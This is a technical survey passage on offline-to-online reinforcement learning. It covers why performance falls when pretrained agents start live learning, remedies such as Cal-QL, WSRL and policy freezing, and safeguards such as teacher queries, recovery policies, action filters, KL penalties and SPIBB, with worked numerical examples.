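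Pretraining can even make an agent perform worse than it would have without it. In *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained agents with new agents that had the same recordings in their stored data. In one comparison the new agent was ahead from the start, and in another the pretrained agent lost its early lead. Shin and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate value estimates and add a second critic. They freeze the policy while it collects some live experience, then train the new critic on this experience and the old data. The policy then learns from a weighted average of the two critics' estimates.

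Across nine simulated running tasks, this raised the total final score from 752 to 939. For a two-legged walker pretrained on random movements, the score rose from 0.1 to 88. These scores were measured after live learning, so they don't show how badly the agents performed during it.

### When the critic underrates everything

A very cautious critic causes the opposite problem. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline algorithm, lowers its value estimates for actions the policy proposes and raises them for actions in the data. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that this can push the estimates far below the return of any real policy, so poor new actions look good by comparison.

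Suppose the pretrained policy's action is worth 10 but the critic's estimate is 1. The agent explores a poor action worth 4, and the live result raises that action's estimate to about 4. The poor action now looks better than the good one, so the policy switches to it. The policy recovers only when live experience has corrected the good action's estimate too. A table of action values that start very low has a similar effect, because whatever the agent tries first looks good.

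Nakamoto and colleagues saw this in a simulated task where a robot arm uses camera images to pick up and place an object. They pretrained agents with four offline algorithms, and all four reached a score of about 0.5. Three then improved slowly, while the CQL agent first lost its skill and needed a lot of live experience to regain it. It recovered during the same period that its Q-values rose to a realistic scale.

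Their remedy, Cal-QL, gives the estimates a floor. A critic is calibrated against a reference policy μ if, in every state *s* in the data,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big] \;\ge\; V^{\mu}(s).$$

The left side is the critic's average estimate for the actions of the pretrained policy π. The right side is the true expected return of μ, usually the policy that produced the data, which engineers can estimate from the recorded returns. CQL adds a penalty to the critic's training loss, and Cal-QL changes one term of it:

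$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q_\theta(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big].$$

In CQL, the first term contains only Q, so training can keep reducing the loss by lowering Q. If the term instead uses the maximum of Q and *V*^μ, lowering Q below *V*^μ no longer reduces it, so the term stops pushing Q down.

If the recorded behaviour in the example earned 6, calibration would keep the good action's estimate at about 6 or above, so the agent would no longer prefer an action worth 4. It could still prefer an action worth 7, even though the good action is worth 10. Calibration therefore protects the agent only against actions worse than the recorded behaviour, and with neural networks even that protection is approximate.

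Cal-QL did better than earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks. According to the method's project page, *Cal QL*, the initial fall in performance was also much smaller in all of them. Nakamoto and colleagues also analyse the total reward an agent loses while it learns, which is more relevant to a risky setting than the final score because it includes the initial fall.

### Starting live learning without the old data

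Cal-QL keeps training on the old data alongside new online experience. That may be too slow with a huge dataset, or impossible if a licence or privacy rule forbids keeping the data. When Zhou and colleagues removed the old data, even the Cal-QL agent's performance dropped at the start of online learning, and after recovering it struggled to improve on its pretrained level.

They describe a "downward spiral" in the critic. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the steps bring no reward. The agent arrives in a state worth 10, but the pessimistic critic estimates its value at 2 because the next action is unfamiliar. The new estimate for the previous step is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, when it should be 9. The step before that gets 1.62, when it should be 8.1. The low values spread backwards through the states the policy visits, just as the reward did in Murphy's grid.

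This is hard to spot from the usual training statistics. Zhou and colleagues trained Cal-QL agents with 0, 5, 10 or 25 per cent old data in each batch. The less old data they used, the larger the critic's error on the old data became, but its error on live data stayed small in every case.

Their method, Warm-Start RL (WSRL), first runs the frozen pretrained policy for 5,000 steps. Both networks then learn from this and later experience, using an ordinary algorithm without pessimism. Without the warm-up, WSRL performed worse or much less consistently in the three environments where they tested this. Collecting new experience also worked better than keeping the same number of steps from the old dataset, probably because the new steps come from states this policy actually reaches. Performance still fell at the start of online learning but recovered quickly.

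Another test of WSRL used a real robot arm that had to insert a plastic block with pegs into a frame. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, the robot succeeded in all 20. A competing system with the same recordings but no pretrained policy succeeded in none of its 20 attempts after 50 minutes.

The warm-up should be no more dangerous than running the pretrained policy, since the policy doesn't change during it. The risk comes in the minutes afterwards, and test scores from before and after learning don't show what the arm did in those minutes.

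### Is the policy or the dataset the better guide?

WSRL discards the old data and keeps the pretrained networks, while another method, RLPD, keeps the old data and starts with random networks. Each clearly beats the other on some tasks. To explain this, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that online learning should stay close to either the pretrained policy or the behaviour in the dataset, whichever performs better.

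They first split the best performance an agent reaches into three parts. Let *J*(πₙ) be the average return of the policy after *n* steps of live learning, and let *J*\* be the return of the pretrained policy or the average return in the dataset, whichever is higher. Then

$$\max_n J(\pi_n) = \underbrace{J^{*}}_{\text{prior}} + \underbrace{\Big(\min_n J(\pi_n) - J^{*}\Big)}_{\text{degradation}} + \underbrace{\Big(\max_n J(\pi_n) - \min_n J(\pi_n)\Big)}_{\text{improvement}}.$$

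If the prior is 0.6 and the agent falls to 0.1 before climbing to 0.9, the parts are 0.6, −0.5 and 0.8. The equation is true by arithmetic, so it explains nothing by itself, but it separates the fall from the final result.

Li, Ni and colleagues then took 21 pairs of dataset and task from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated problems, covering running, mazes, a robot hand and a kitchen. They pretrained agents on each pair in three ways, using Cal-QL, another offline algorithm called ReBRAC, and behavioural cloning, for a total of 63 settings. In each setting, they compared the better of two methods that stay close to the pretrained policy with the better of two that rely on the old data. The first two methods were a warm-up and keeping the restrictions used in pretraining. The other two replayed the old data, either with the pretrained networks or after resetting them to random weights.

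| Result of live learning | Policy better than dataset | About equal | Dataset better than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying close to the policy worked better | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Relying on the old data worked better | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule correctly predicted the result in 45 of the 63 settings, and the opposite happened in 3. Always guessing the most common result would have been right in 27. Li, Ni and colleagues used a margin of 0.05 to define "about equal". With a margin of 0.1, the rule is right in only 37 settings.

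Two tasks show why the rule is plausible. In one maze, 11 per cent of the recordings reached the goal, the Cal-QL policy reached it 25 per cent of the time, and WSRL easily beat RLPD. In a robot-hand task, all 36 recordings were successful, but the Cal-QL policy succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, and RLPD easily beat WSRL.

The rule predicts which approach ends up with more reward. The sizes of the falls give a different ranking. The next table shows averages for the 32 settings in which the policy was better than the dataset, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert level:

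| Method | Largest fall in the first 50,000 steps | Best gain over the prior in 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Warm-up | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Pretraining restrictions kept | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Old data replayed | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Old data replayed, networks reset | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Old data replayed, restrictions kept | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Warm-up produced the largest gain, but performance dropped by about a third of the full scale along the way. Replaying old data while keeping the restrictions produced a little over half the gain with about a fifth of the drop, so it could be the better choice on a fragile machine. The results vary widely between tasks, so the small difference between warm-up and no special measures means little.

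The degradation figures can overstate the harm from live learning when the policy starts out worse than the dataset. In the robot-hand task, the prior is 1 and the policy starts at about 0.01, so the degradation is at least 0.99 even if live learning does no harm.

### Two problems in the policy network

Most of these explanations place the problem in the critic. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) identifies a separate problem in the policy. Many methods keep a cloning loss during live learning to hold the policy close to the teacher's behaviour. If engineers delete the old data, the same loss trains the policy to copy the agent's own recent actions. Those actions are few and similar, so the policy's actions become less and less varied. The critic then learns from less varied experience and gets worse at telling good states from bad ones.

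They propose to stop cloning and freeze the pretrained policy. In the simplest version, the frozen policy generates 32 or 64 possible actions at each step, and the agent takes the one the critic scores highest. Only the critic keeps learning. They tested three algorithms on 35 tasks from OGBench, another collection of simulated robot problems, and freezing generally improved online learning.

With an algorithm called FQL, the success rate on a task with two cubes was 0 per cent when cloning continued and 98 per cent when the policy was frozen. On a task where a four-legged robot dribbles a football, freezing the policy raised the success rate from 0 to 30 per cent, though results varied widely between runs. FQL acts with a second, faster policy, which training keeps close to the frozen one. When Islam and colleagues removed this constraint, the success rate fell to 0 on both tasks.

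Making the cloning loss ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse. Stopping cloning late helped less than stopping it at once. In a separate test with the two cubes, the final success rate was 85 per cent when cloning stopped immediately, 71 per cent when it stopped after 200,000 steps and 40 per cent when it never stopped. But freezing worked only with policies that can represent several distinct good actions in the same state. Policies that add bell-curve noise to a single action collapsed with or without cloning.

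Even if the pretrained policy is frozen, a critic that chooses among its proposed actions can make a rare action common. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous action a probability of 1 per cent. In a set of 32 proposals, that action appears about 28 per cent of the time. If the critic wrongly rates it highest whenever it appears, the agent takes it about 28 times as often as the pretrained policy would.

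In *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite danger, a policy network that has become too rigid. Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data, which they measure roughly by the fraction of its units that are active. In a maze task, they pretrained agents for between 250,000 and 2 million updates. All the agents scored similarly before online learning, but those pretrained for longer had fewer active units and improved less afterwards. This is a correlation, and longer pretraining may also have changed the critic.

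The REFIT method creates a new policy network with random weights and freezes half of its units. It trains the rest to copy the pretrained policy, then unfreezes all the units for live learning. The agent keeps its old critic. REFIT raised the total score on 16 tasks by 35 per cent with the IQL algorithm and by 20 per cent with Cal-QL.

REFIT's gains were uneven. It raised the IQL agent's score on a button puzzle from 25 to 99, and that increase made up a quarter of the total IQL gain. But it lowered the Cal-QL agent's score on one running task from 65 to 51.

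A further test on six tasks supports the explanation. The total score was 362 with the original IQL policy, 402 after resetting the policy to random weights, 445 after also copying the old behaviour, and 472 with the temporary freezing as well. Resetting alone therefore improved the final result, but in a risky setting it would be dangerous because the robot would start live learning by acting at random.

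### Keeping, warming up or replacing the critic

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in success to a critic trained only on the old data. The second stage of their three-stage method for training robot models, described earlier, applies Cal-QL's floor to the robot's own trial runs as well as to the expert demonstrations. They report that this reduces the drop and that the full method trains 32.5 per cent faster.

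Their third stage relies heavily on the critic. The policy proposes several actions for a state from the robot's own experience, and training discards those the critic rates below their average. The policy then learns to copy the remaining actions, with more weight on those rated higher, unless the critic rates the action the robot originally took at least as high as the average. Zhang and colleagues prove that this improves the policy if the critic's estimates are consistent. But if the critic overrates a dangerous action, it makes the policy more likely to choose that action.

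Dong and colleagues, by contrast, found that a pretrained critic was usually no better than one with random weights. They also tried three ways of improving the pretrained critic before live learning by training it with policies that sought higher-valued actions, but none helped.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, recommend pretraining only the policy, by cloning, and not the critic. They then create a new critic and briefly train both on the old data before live learning begins. On one set of button puzzles, this raised FQL's final success rate from less than 40 per cent to about 70 per cent. On three other robot-arm tasks, the results were mostly about the same.

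A 4-by-4 grid with several hazardous states illustrates the problem. Throughout online learning, the inherited critic's estimates stayed further from the true values than the new critic's did. But the grid was designed with a mismatch between the old data and the true values, so it shows only that an inherited critic can be harmful.

### Do the different settings explain the disagreement?

The studies disagree about the critic partly because they used different data. Zhou and colleagues found that a pretrained critic sped up learning in mazes, where the recordings covered many different routes, but not in some other tasks with narrower data. Dong and colleagues used expert demonstrations, which are narrow. They also added these demonstrations to the stored data the agent learned from during live training, so their randomly initialized critic could learn from them too, which would not be possible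 for an agent without the old data.

Breadth alone doesn't settle the question, because the critic-free study found gains on datasets it describes as full of poor and failed attempts. However, its new critic was briefly trained on the old data before live learning began, so "no pretrained critic" here means a short period of such training instead of a long one.

Freezing the old policy and replacing it with a new network both preserve the old behaviour and leave some other part of the agent free to learn, but the studies used them under different conditions. Islam and colleagues froze the policy in agents that had lost access to the old data, and the agents kept learning through the critic or a second policy. Huang, Qing and colleagues needed the old data to copy the behaviour into the new network, and they used simpler policies that had to change to improve. Neither study tested the other's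 method, so it's unclear which would work better on the same robot.

The results on warm-up are harder to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues call it crucial, whereas Li, Ni and colleagues found that it barely reduced the average fall. Zhou and colleagues made four updates per live step and used ten critic networks, while Li, Ni and colleagues made one update per step. Frequent updates on a small amount of new data may make warm-up more important, but neither study isolates this effect. Islam and colleagues found that 25,000 warm-up steps prevented a complete collapse when cloning continued, but freezing the policy still worked much better. This suggests an agent can have a badly adjusted critic and a deteriorating policy at the same time.

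### What a temporary fall could cost

Nearly all of these results are rewards or success rates in simulators. They don't count broken parts, injuries or near misses. In many of the tasks, the agent gets the same low reward for every failure. For example, a robot arm inserting a peg scores 0 whether it stops short of the hole or jams the peg and breaks its gripper. A critic trained on such rewards can't learn to prefer the harmless failure, however accurate its estimates are.

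A low score can therefore be harmless. The competing system in the real peg test scored 0 out of 20, often because it stalled in an unfamiliar position. A stationary arm is unlikely to hurt anyone, but an arm that got the same score while swinging into its surroundings would be a serious safety problem.

The harm from even a short decline in performance can outweigh the later improvement for a long time. Suppose a robot drops 5 per cent of the glass vials it handles. During live learning, it drops 60 per cent for 200 attempts, and afterwards only 1 per cent. It therefore drops 110 extra vials while learning. The improved robot drops 4 fewer per 100 attempts, so it needs 2,750 more attempts to make up the loss. A graph of its success rate would still show a brief dip followed by a clear improvement.

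The dip in performance is also temporary only because someone or something resets the machine after a failure. A simulator does this automatically, but a real helicopter that crashes during the dip can't go on to recover. The average performance of simulated agents that crashed and carried on is therefore weak evidence of whether a real helicopter would survive.

Long gaps between tests can also hide a drop in performance. Li, Ni and colleagues tested their agents every 5,000 steps, and Islam and colleagues every 100,000. On a robot that takes ten actions a second, these intervals last about 8 minutes and nearly 3 hours. An agent could become dangerous and recover between two tests, and the published curve would not show it.

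## Safeguards for learning after initialization

The methods that limit a temporary fall in reward don't check whether an individual action is dangerous. Other safeguards step in at the moment of danger or restrict how far the policy can change. There are four main kinds:

| Safeguard | Trigger | Action taken | Assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a teacher | The agent is unsure | The teacher chooses the action | The agent notices its ignorance in time | The agent is confident and wrong, or asks too late |
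| Recovery policy | Predicted danger exceeds a limit | A second policy takes over | The prediction is right and escape is still possible | Neither the predictor nor the policy has data on this danger |
| Blocking actions | A proposed action fails a safety check | A filter changes or replaces the action | The check uses a correct model | The model is wrong, or no safe action is left |
| Staying close | The new policy departs from the initial one | A penalty or rule holds it back | The initial policy is safe in the states the agent reaches | The initial policy's gaps and mistakes remain |

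### Asking a teacher

In Clouse's 1997 method, the agent asks a teacher for an action, carries it out as if it were its own choice, and learns from the reward. García and Fernández describe two rules for when the agent asks. It can ask on a fixed percentage of steps throughout training, or whenever the highest and lowest Q-values in the current state are very similar, which means it has no strong preference between actions.

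They point out that the second rule works badly in mazes, where the true Q-values are similar because the cells are so well connected. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1, γ is 0.99 and the agent is ten steps away. The right move has a value of 0.99⁹, or 0.914. A wrong move adds only two steps, one out and one back, so its value is 0.99¹¹, or 0.895. The gap is only about 0.02, so with a threshold of 0.05, even an agent that has learned the maze perfectly would keep asking for help it doesn't need.

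The opposite mistake, not asking when the agent needs help, is more dangerous. Suppose a teacher has demonstrated one action beside a cliff. That action now has a Q-value of 5, and the other three still have their starting value of 0. Because the gap is large, the agent doesn't ask, although it has no evidence about the other three actions, one of which is fatal. The gap between Q-values indicates how much the choice seems to matter, not how much evidence supports the estimates, which is why PI-SRL measures the distance to known states instead.

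The teacher can also decide when to step in. García and Fernández describe a robot whose teacher pressed a joystick button to punish it and take control. The teacher then drove the robot to a suitable place to continue. With this approach, the robot doesn't need to measure its own uncertainty, but somebody has to watch it all the time.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives an algorithm for deciding when to ask for help, with a guarantee that the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero as the agent runs longer. Earlier results implied this only for the average chance per step, a much weaker guarantee. Over a million steps, an average chance of 0.1 per cent means about 1,000 catastrophes for an agent that could survive them. Plaut and colleagues later proved that an agent can also earn high reward while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps, even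 when some errors are irreversible. The proof relies on the agent transferring what it learns between similar states, so it needs a measure of similarity that separates safe states from fatal ones.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) builds uncertainty about the teacher into the agent's policy. The agent considers several models of the teacher and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. If one model has the teacher braking 90 per cent of the time and accelerating 10 per cent, and another has 50 per cent for each, the agent brakes with a probability of 50 per cent and accelerates with a probability of 10 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent is the probability that it asks the teacher. The paper proves an upper limit on how likely an event is under the agent if that event would have been unlikely with the teacher in control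 throughout. However, calculating the policy exactly is impractical, and the teacher must always be available to answer.

### Failure-Aware RL

A ball rolling towards the edge of a table leaves no time to ask. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, therefore train a recovery policy in advance. They are concerned with failures that a robot can't undo without a person's help, such as breaking a glass or knocking an object out of reach. Their benchmark, FailureBench, has four simulated tasks for a robot arm:

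- In Bounded Push, the arm pushes a puck to a target and fails if the puck leaves the workspace.
- In Bounded Soccer, it hits a ball towards a goal and fails if the ball crosses a boundary.
- In Fragile Push Wall, it pushes a fragile object to a target behind a wall and fails if the object hits the wall.
- In Obstructed Push, it pushes an object past a fragile vase and fails if anything touches the vase.

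The data for each task included 20 mediocre demonstrations, 120 scripted recoveries from near-failure states, and between 20,000 and 200,000 sequences containing failures. The failures came from adding noise to the pretrained policy's actions and were meant to resemble the accidents that exploration causes.

The failure predictor is a world model trained on the demonstrations and the failures. When the task policy proposes an action, the world model simulates the next *H* steps and estimates the cost ĉ of each, where a failure costs 1. The system then adds up the estimates, with later ones counting for less:

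$$C_H = \sum_{i=0}^{H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i}\;\hat c_{t+i}$$

If the discounted total of the predicted costs exceeds a set limit, the recovery policy acts instead of the task policy. For instance, with a discount of 0.9, predicted costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.4 add up to about 0.41, which would trigger a recovery at a limit of 0.3. The task policy learns from everything the robot does, including the recoveries, while the predictor and the recovery policy stay fixed during live learning. Li and colleagues say they keep the recovery policy fixed because failure data are scarce.

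They compared this system with Uni-O4, the same learning method without the safeguard. Over a million steps of live learning, the safeguard reduced the number of failed episodes by 43.6 per cent on average and by 65.8 per cent at best. The unprotected agent therefore failed roughly 1.8 times as often. The next table gives the number of failed episodes for the full system and for two versions in which Li and colleagues replaced one part:

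| Task | Full system | Simpler predictor | Planner instead of recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The simpler predictor is a critic that estimates the chance of a future failure without simulating the steps in between. The planner samples many sequences of actions, discards those the world model predicts are unsafe and picks the best of the rest. Both did worst with the rolling ball. On Obstructed Push, the full system's count varied by about 700 between runs, so the differences on that task mean little.

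Even the full system failed often. On Fragile Push Wall, it had one failed episode per 295 steps. At the real robot's five actions per second, that would be about one failure a minute, which may be acceptable with a plastic puck but not with glass.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained policies with three standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which got much lower returns. On Fragile Push Wall, the worst of the three averaged −995, compared with 3,220 for the full system. The paper summarizes the advantage as over 800 per cent, but that percentage means little when some of the returns are negative. The comparison covers only reward, so it doesn't show which method had the fewest failures.

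### Trials on a real robot arm

Li and colleagues then used a Franka robot arm on three similar tasks: pushing a supposedly fragile object behind a wall, pushing an object while a person moved a decorative flower into the way, and kicking a ball across uneven turf. For each task, an operator spent 30 to 60 minutes recording demonstrations by remote control, and deliberately steered the robot into failure in some of them.

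During 50 training episodes per task, failures fell by an average of 73.1 per cent compared with Uni-O4. This figure counts state-action pairs, so one failure lasting ten steps may count ten times. The number of times a person had to help may therefore have fallen by a larger or smaller percentage.

Performance rose by 11.3 per cent on average, but this compares the protected robot with itself before live learning. By the same calculation, the unprotected robot improved by 15 per cent:

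| Task | Uni-O4 before | Uni-O4 after | Protected robot before | Protected robot after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile object | 343 | 369 | 350 | 364 |
| Moving obstacle | 263 | 308 | 321 | 385 |
| Ball on turf | 513 | 616 | 579 | 639 |

The protected robot finished ahead on two of the three tasks, but it also started ahead on all three, perhaps because the recovery policy was already helping. The trials are good evidence that a robot can improve with far fewer failures. But because of that early lead, and because scores varied widely between attempts, they are weak evidence that the safeguard itself helps the robot improve.

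### Does the theorem hold in unfamiliar states?

Li and colleagues also prove that replacing risky actions should increase reward. They assume that

1. the task policy sometimes proposes risky actions
2. in any state, the recovery policy chooses a safe action with a probability of at least 1 − ε
3. where both kinds of action exist, safe actions have a higher average advantage than risky ones, by at least δ.

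An action's advantage is how much more return it brings than the policy's average choice in the same state. If *p* is the average probability of a risky proposal, the improvement exceeds that of the unprotected agent by at least

$$p\,\delta\,(1-\varepsilon) - O(\varepsilon),$$

where the last term is a penalty that grows in proportion to ε.

The first assumption holds for almost any agent that explores. The second is much harder to satisfy, because "any state" includes states that no recovery demonstration covers. A policy that has learned to pull back a sliding puck may fail to recover one standing on its edge. In that state, ε could be close to 1, and the guarantee would be useless. If the ball has already left the arm's reach, no safe action exists and the assumption is false. The third assumption can fail even in familiar states. In PI-SRL's parking task, for example, driving closer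 to the obstacle earned more reward.

The theorem also assumes that the division into safe and risky actions is known, whereas the robot has to rely on its world model. If the model wrongly predicts that an action is harmless, the recovery policy never takes control. For example, if the model detects 90 per cent of approaching failures and the recovery policy averts 80 per cent of those, together they prevent 72 per cent of all approaching failures. If both rates drop to 50 per cent in unfamiliar states, they prevent only 25 per cent.

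The proof is also limited because it measures the average advantage of the actions the robot carries out, which is zero by definition for a policy's own actions. The result therefore concerns how well the robot behaves while the recovery policy is available to correct it, not how much the task policy learns.

### Falling back on a cautious initial policy

Wendl and colleagues use the initial policy itself for recovery. Their algorithm, SOOPER, needs a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data, and a budget *d* for the safety costs of each episode. Before acting, the agent calculates

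$$c_{<t} + \gamma^{t} Q_c(s_t,a_t),$$

where the first term is the cost so far and the second is the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches *d*, the cautious policy acts instead.

The agent makes its cost prediction deliberately pessimistic by training several models of its environment and adding a penalty wherever they disagree. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the models predict a further 3. Ignoring discounting, the agent may explore if the penalty is 2, but not if it is 4, because the total would then be 11.

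The agent practises inside its learned model. Each run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the return that policy would have earned from there. This rewards the agent for finding better routes that never trigger the takeover. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a radio-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. In five repetitions, the car stayed within the safety limit throughout learning and ended with about twice the initial policy's reward.

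Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the limit. The proof requires the initial policy to be safe under every plausible model of the environment and the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty to be reliable. In an unfamiliar state, all the models may make the same mistake. Because they agree, the added penalty is small and the agent goes ahead. The limit also applies only to expected total cost, so the agent could still enter a particular catastrophic state. The paper leaves constraints against such states to future work.

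### Blocking unsafe actions

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) distinguishes three ways to block an unsafe action. Masking limits the agent's choices to verified actions, replacement substitutes a verified action, and projection changes the proposed action only as much as necessary to make it safe. Some systems combine these methods. For example, the filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) lets safe actions through, searches for a similar safe action when the proposed one fails the check, and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none.

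A filter that checks only the next step can act too late. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. If the filter first intervenes 10 metres from a stationary lorry, no safe action is left. Xu and colleagues instead check whether every vehicle could still brake to a standstill along its route after the proposed action. If so, braking remains a safe choice at the next step.

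One experiment tested filters on simulated driving policies chosen because they were fast and unsafe. As the policies learned further, they had 2.29 collisions per kilometre without a filter and 0.96 with a reward that penalized risky actions. With the best filter that looked one step ahead, the rate was 0.05. With each of three filters that checked for a way to stop, the policies had no collisions in 20 training runs.

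Training with the filter also made the policies themselves safer, because Xu and colleagues subtracted reward whenever the filter corrected an action. When they later switched the filter off, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89. Policies trained without a filter and with their original reward still had 0.59 collisions per kilometre.

These results depend on the filter having an exact model of how each vehicle moves and on all vehicles sharing their positions and routes without delay. The simulator used the same equations as the filter. A car on a wet road might brake at only 3 metres per second squared and so need 32 metres to stop. A filter based on a stopping distance of 16 metres would then approve actions that lead to a crash. The filter also covers only the hazards in its model. When Xu and colleagues compared their policies with recorded human drivers, they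 left out periods with pedestrians.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a valid filter keeps training safe throughout, and that a sufficiently permissive one doesn't lower the final reward. Meeting both conditions is hard when knowledge is incomplete. A filter that forbids every unverified action would stop the delivery robot from trying its shortcut, while one that allows the shortcut may wrongly treat the stairwell as safe.

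### Safeguards have gaps of their own

A filter can even put the agent in an unfamiliar situation. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a car that has learned from demonstrations to follow another car at a safe distance. It occasionally accelerates and gets too close because of a small imitation error. A filter added after training then leaves only one safe action, moving onto the side strip. The demonstrations did not include returning from the strip, so the car stays there forever. Training with the filter on would at least let the agent experience such states before anyone relies on it.

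Filters that learn from data have the same coverage problem as the policies they protect. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) adapts a filter from simulation to a real humanoid robot using 157 remote-controlled runs. The robot counts as unsafe when the nearest obstacle is less than a metre away. This definition doesn't directly cover a descending staircase, where the hazard is missing floor, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't change that.

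A safeguard also needs data from its own behaviour. In *FAITH* (2026), a learned filter became less safe when training no longer included runs by its backup policy, probably because its critic then had to evaluate states missing from its data. Collecting such runs means letting the backup policy take over near danger, where it might fail. A careful operator will avoid these situations, which leaves the same shortage of unsafe examples that Xue and colleagues set out to address.

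### A penalty for leaving the initial policy

Instead of checking each action, engineers can hold the whole policy close to the one they tested. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step:

$$\tilde r = r - \alpha \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}.$$

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the initial policy and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two policies agree and large when the current policy often takes actions that the initial policy almost never takes.

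The cloned driver from earlier brakes before a bend 98 per cent of the time, coasts 1 per cent and accelerates 1 per cent. A new policy that brakes half the time and coasts half the time has a divergence of 1.62. One that brakes half the time and accelerates half the time has the same divergence, although coasting is nearly harmless and accelerating is disastrous. The penalty measures how unusual an action is, so it prevents accidents only if the initial policy's usual actions are safe.

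In states far from the demonstrations, they may not be. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that neural-network clones became more certain of their actions in such states, when they should have become less so. For policies that add bell-curve noise to a preferred action, the penalty includes

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

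where μ and μ₀ are the two policies' preferred actions and σ₀ is the spread of the initial policy's actions. If the preferred actions differ by 1, this term is 0.5 at a spread of 1 but 50 at a spread of 0.1. The penalty therefore pulls hardest towards the initial policy exactly where that policy is guessing. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, and the agents learned much better.

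An initial policy that represents its uncertainty accurately causes the opposite problem, because the penalty then hardly restrains the agent in unfamiliar states. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves an extreme version of this for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its teacher's behaviour. One such explanation is that the teacher will act as before until some new event happens and will then pursue the agent's reward whatever the consequences. Data from before the event can't rule this out. If that explanation takes 20 more bits to describe than the ordinary one, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight. The agent can therefore switch to the reckless behaviour after the event with a total penalty of about 20 bits, however safe the teacher was.

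Real systems only approximate this imitator. When Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with such a penalty, its behaviour was bad but not catastrophic. In theory, an initial policy that asks for help when it is uncertain, as in the 2021 method, could avoid the problem.

### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

A stricter approach forbids changes to the policy where data are scarce. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method that takes an existing policy, the baseline, and a fixed set of records, and counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. SPIBB gives the remaining probability to the best of the actions that meet the threshold.

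Suppose a baseline has visited a state 400 times and the threshold is 50:

| Action | Baseline probability | Count | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 70% | 280 | 0% |
| Coast | 20% | 80 | 90% |
| Steer left | 9% | 36 | 9% |
| Steer right | 1% | 4 | 1% |

Braking and coasting both have enough data, and coasting has the higher estimated value, so it receives their combined probability. The other two actions keep their existing probabilities, regardless of their estimated values.

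With high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline, but this guarantee requires a lot of data. For a grid with 25 states and four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns between −1 and 1, the formula in *More for Less* (2023) requires about 33 million examples of an action before SPIBB can change that action's probability, if the loss is to be at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. In practice, Laroche and colleagues choose a much lower threshold by experiment. With neural networks, they also have to estimate the counts, so a network can again mistake new states for familiar ones.

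The rule preserves bad habits as well as good ones. If steering right in the example leads off the road, SPIBB keeps doing it on 1 per cent of visits regardless of its estimated value, as *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) confirms. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. This variant was even safer in their experiments, but it loses the guarantee.

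### What staying close preserves

SPIBB would keep the delivery robot on the familiar route permanently. The baseline never takes the short cut, so the probability of taking it stays at 0 and the robot collects no more data about it. If the baseline took the short cut on 1 per cent of runs, the robot would need about 5,000 runs to collect 50 examples. A KL penalty also rules out any action with an initial probability of 0, because the penalty for trying it is infinite.

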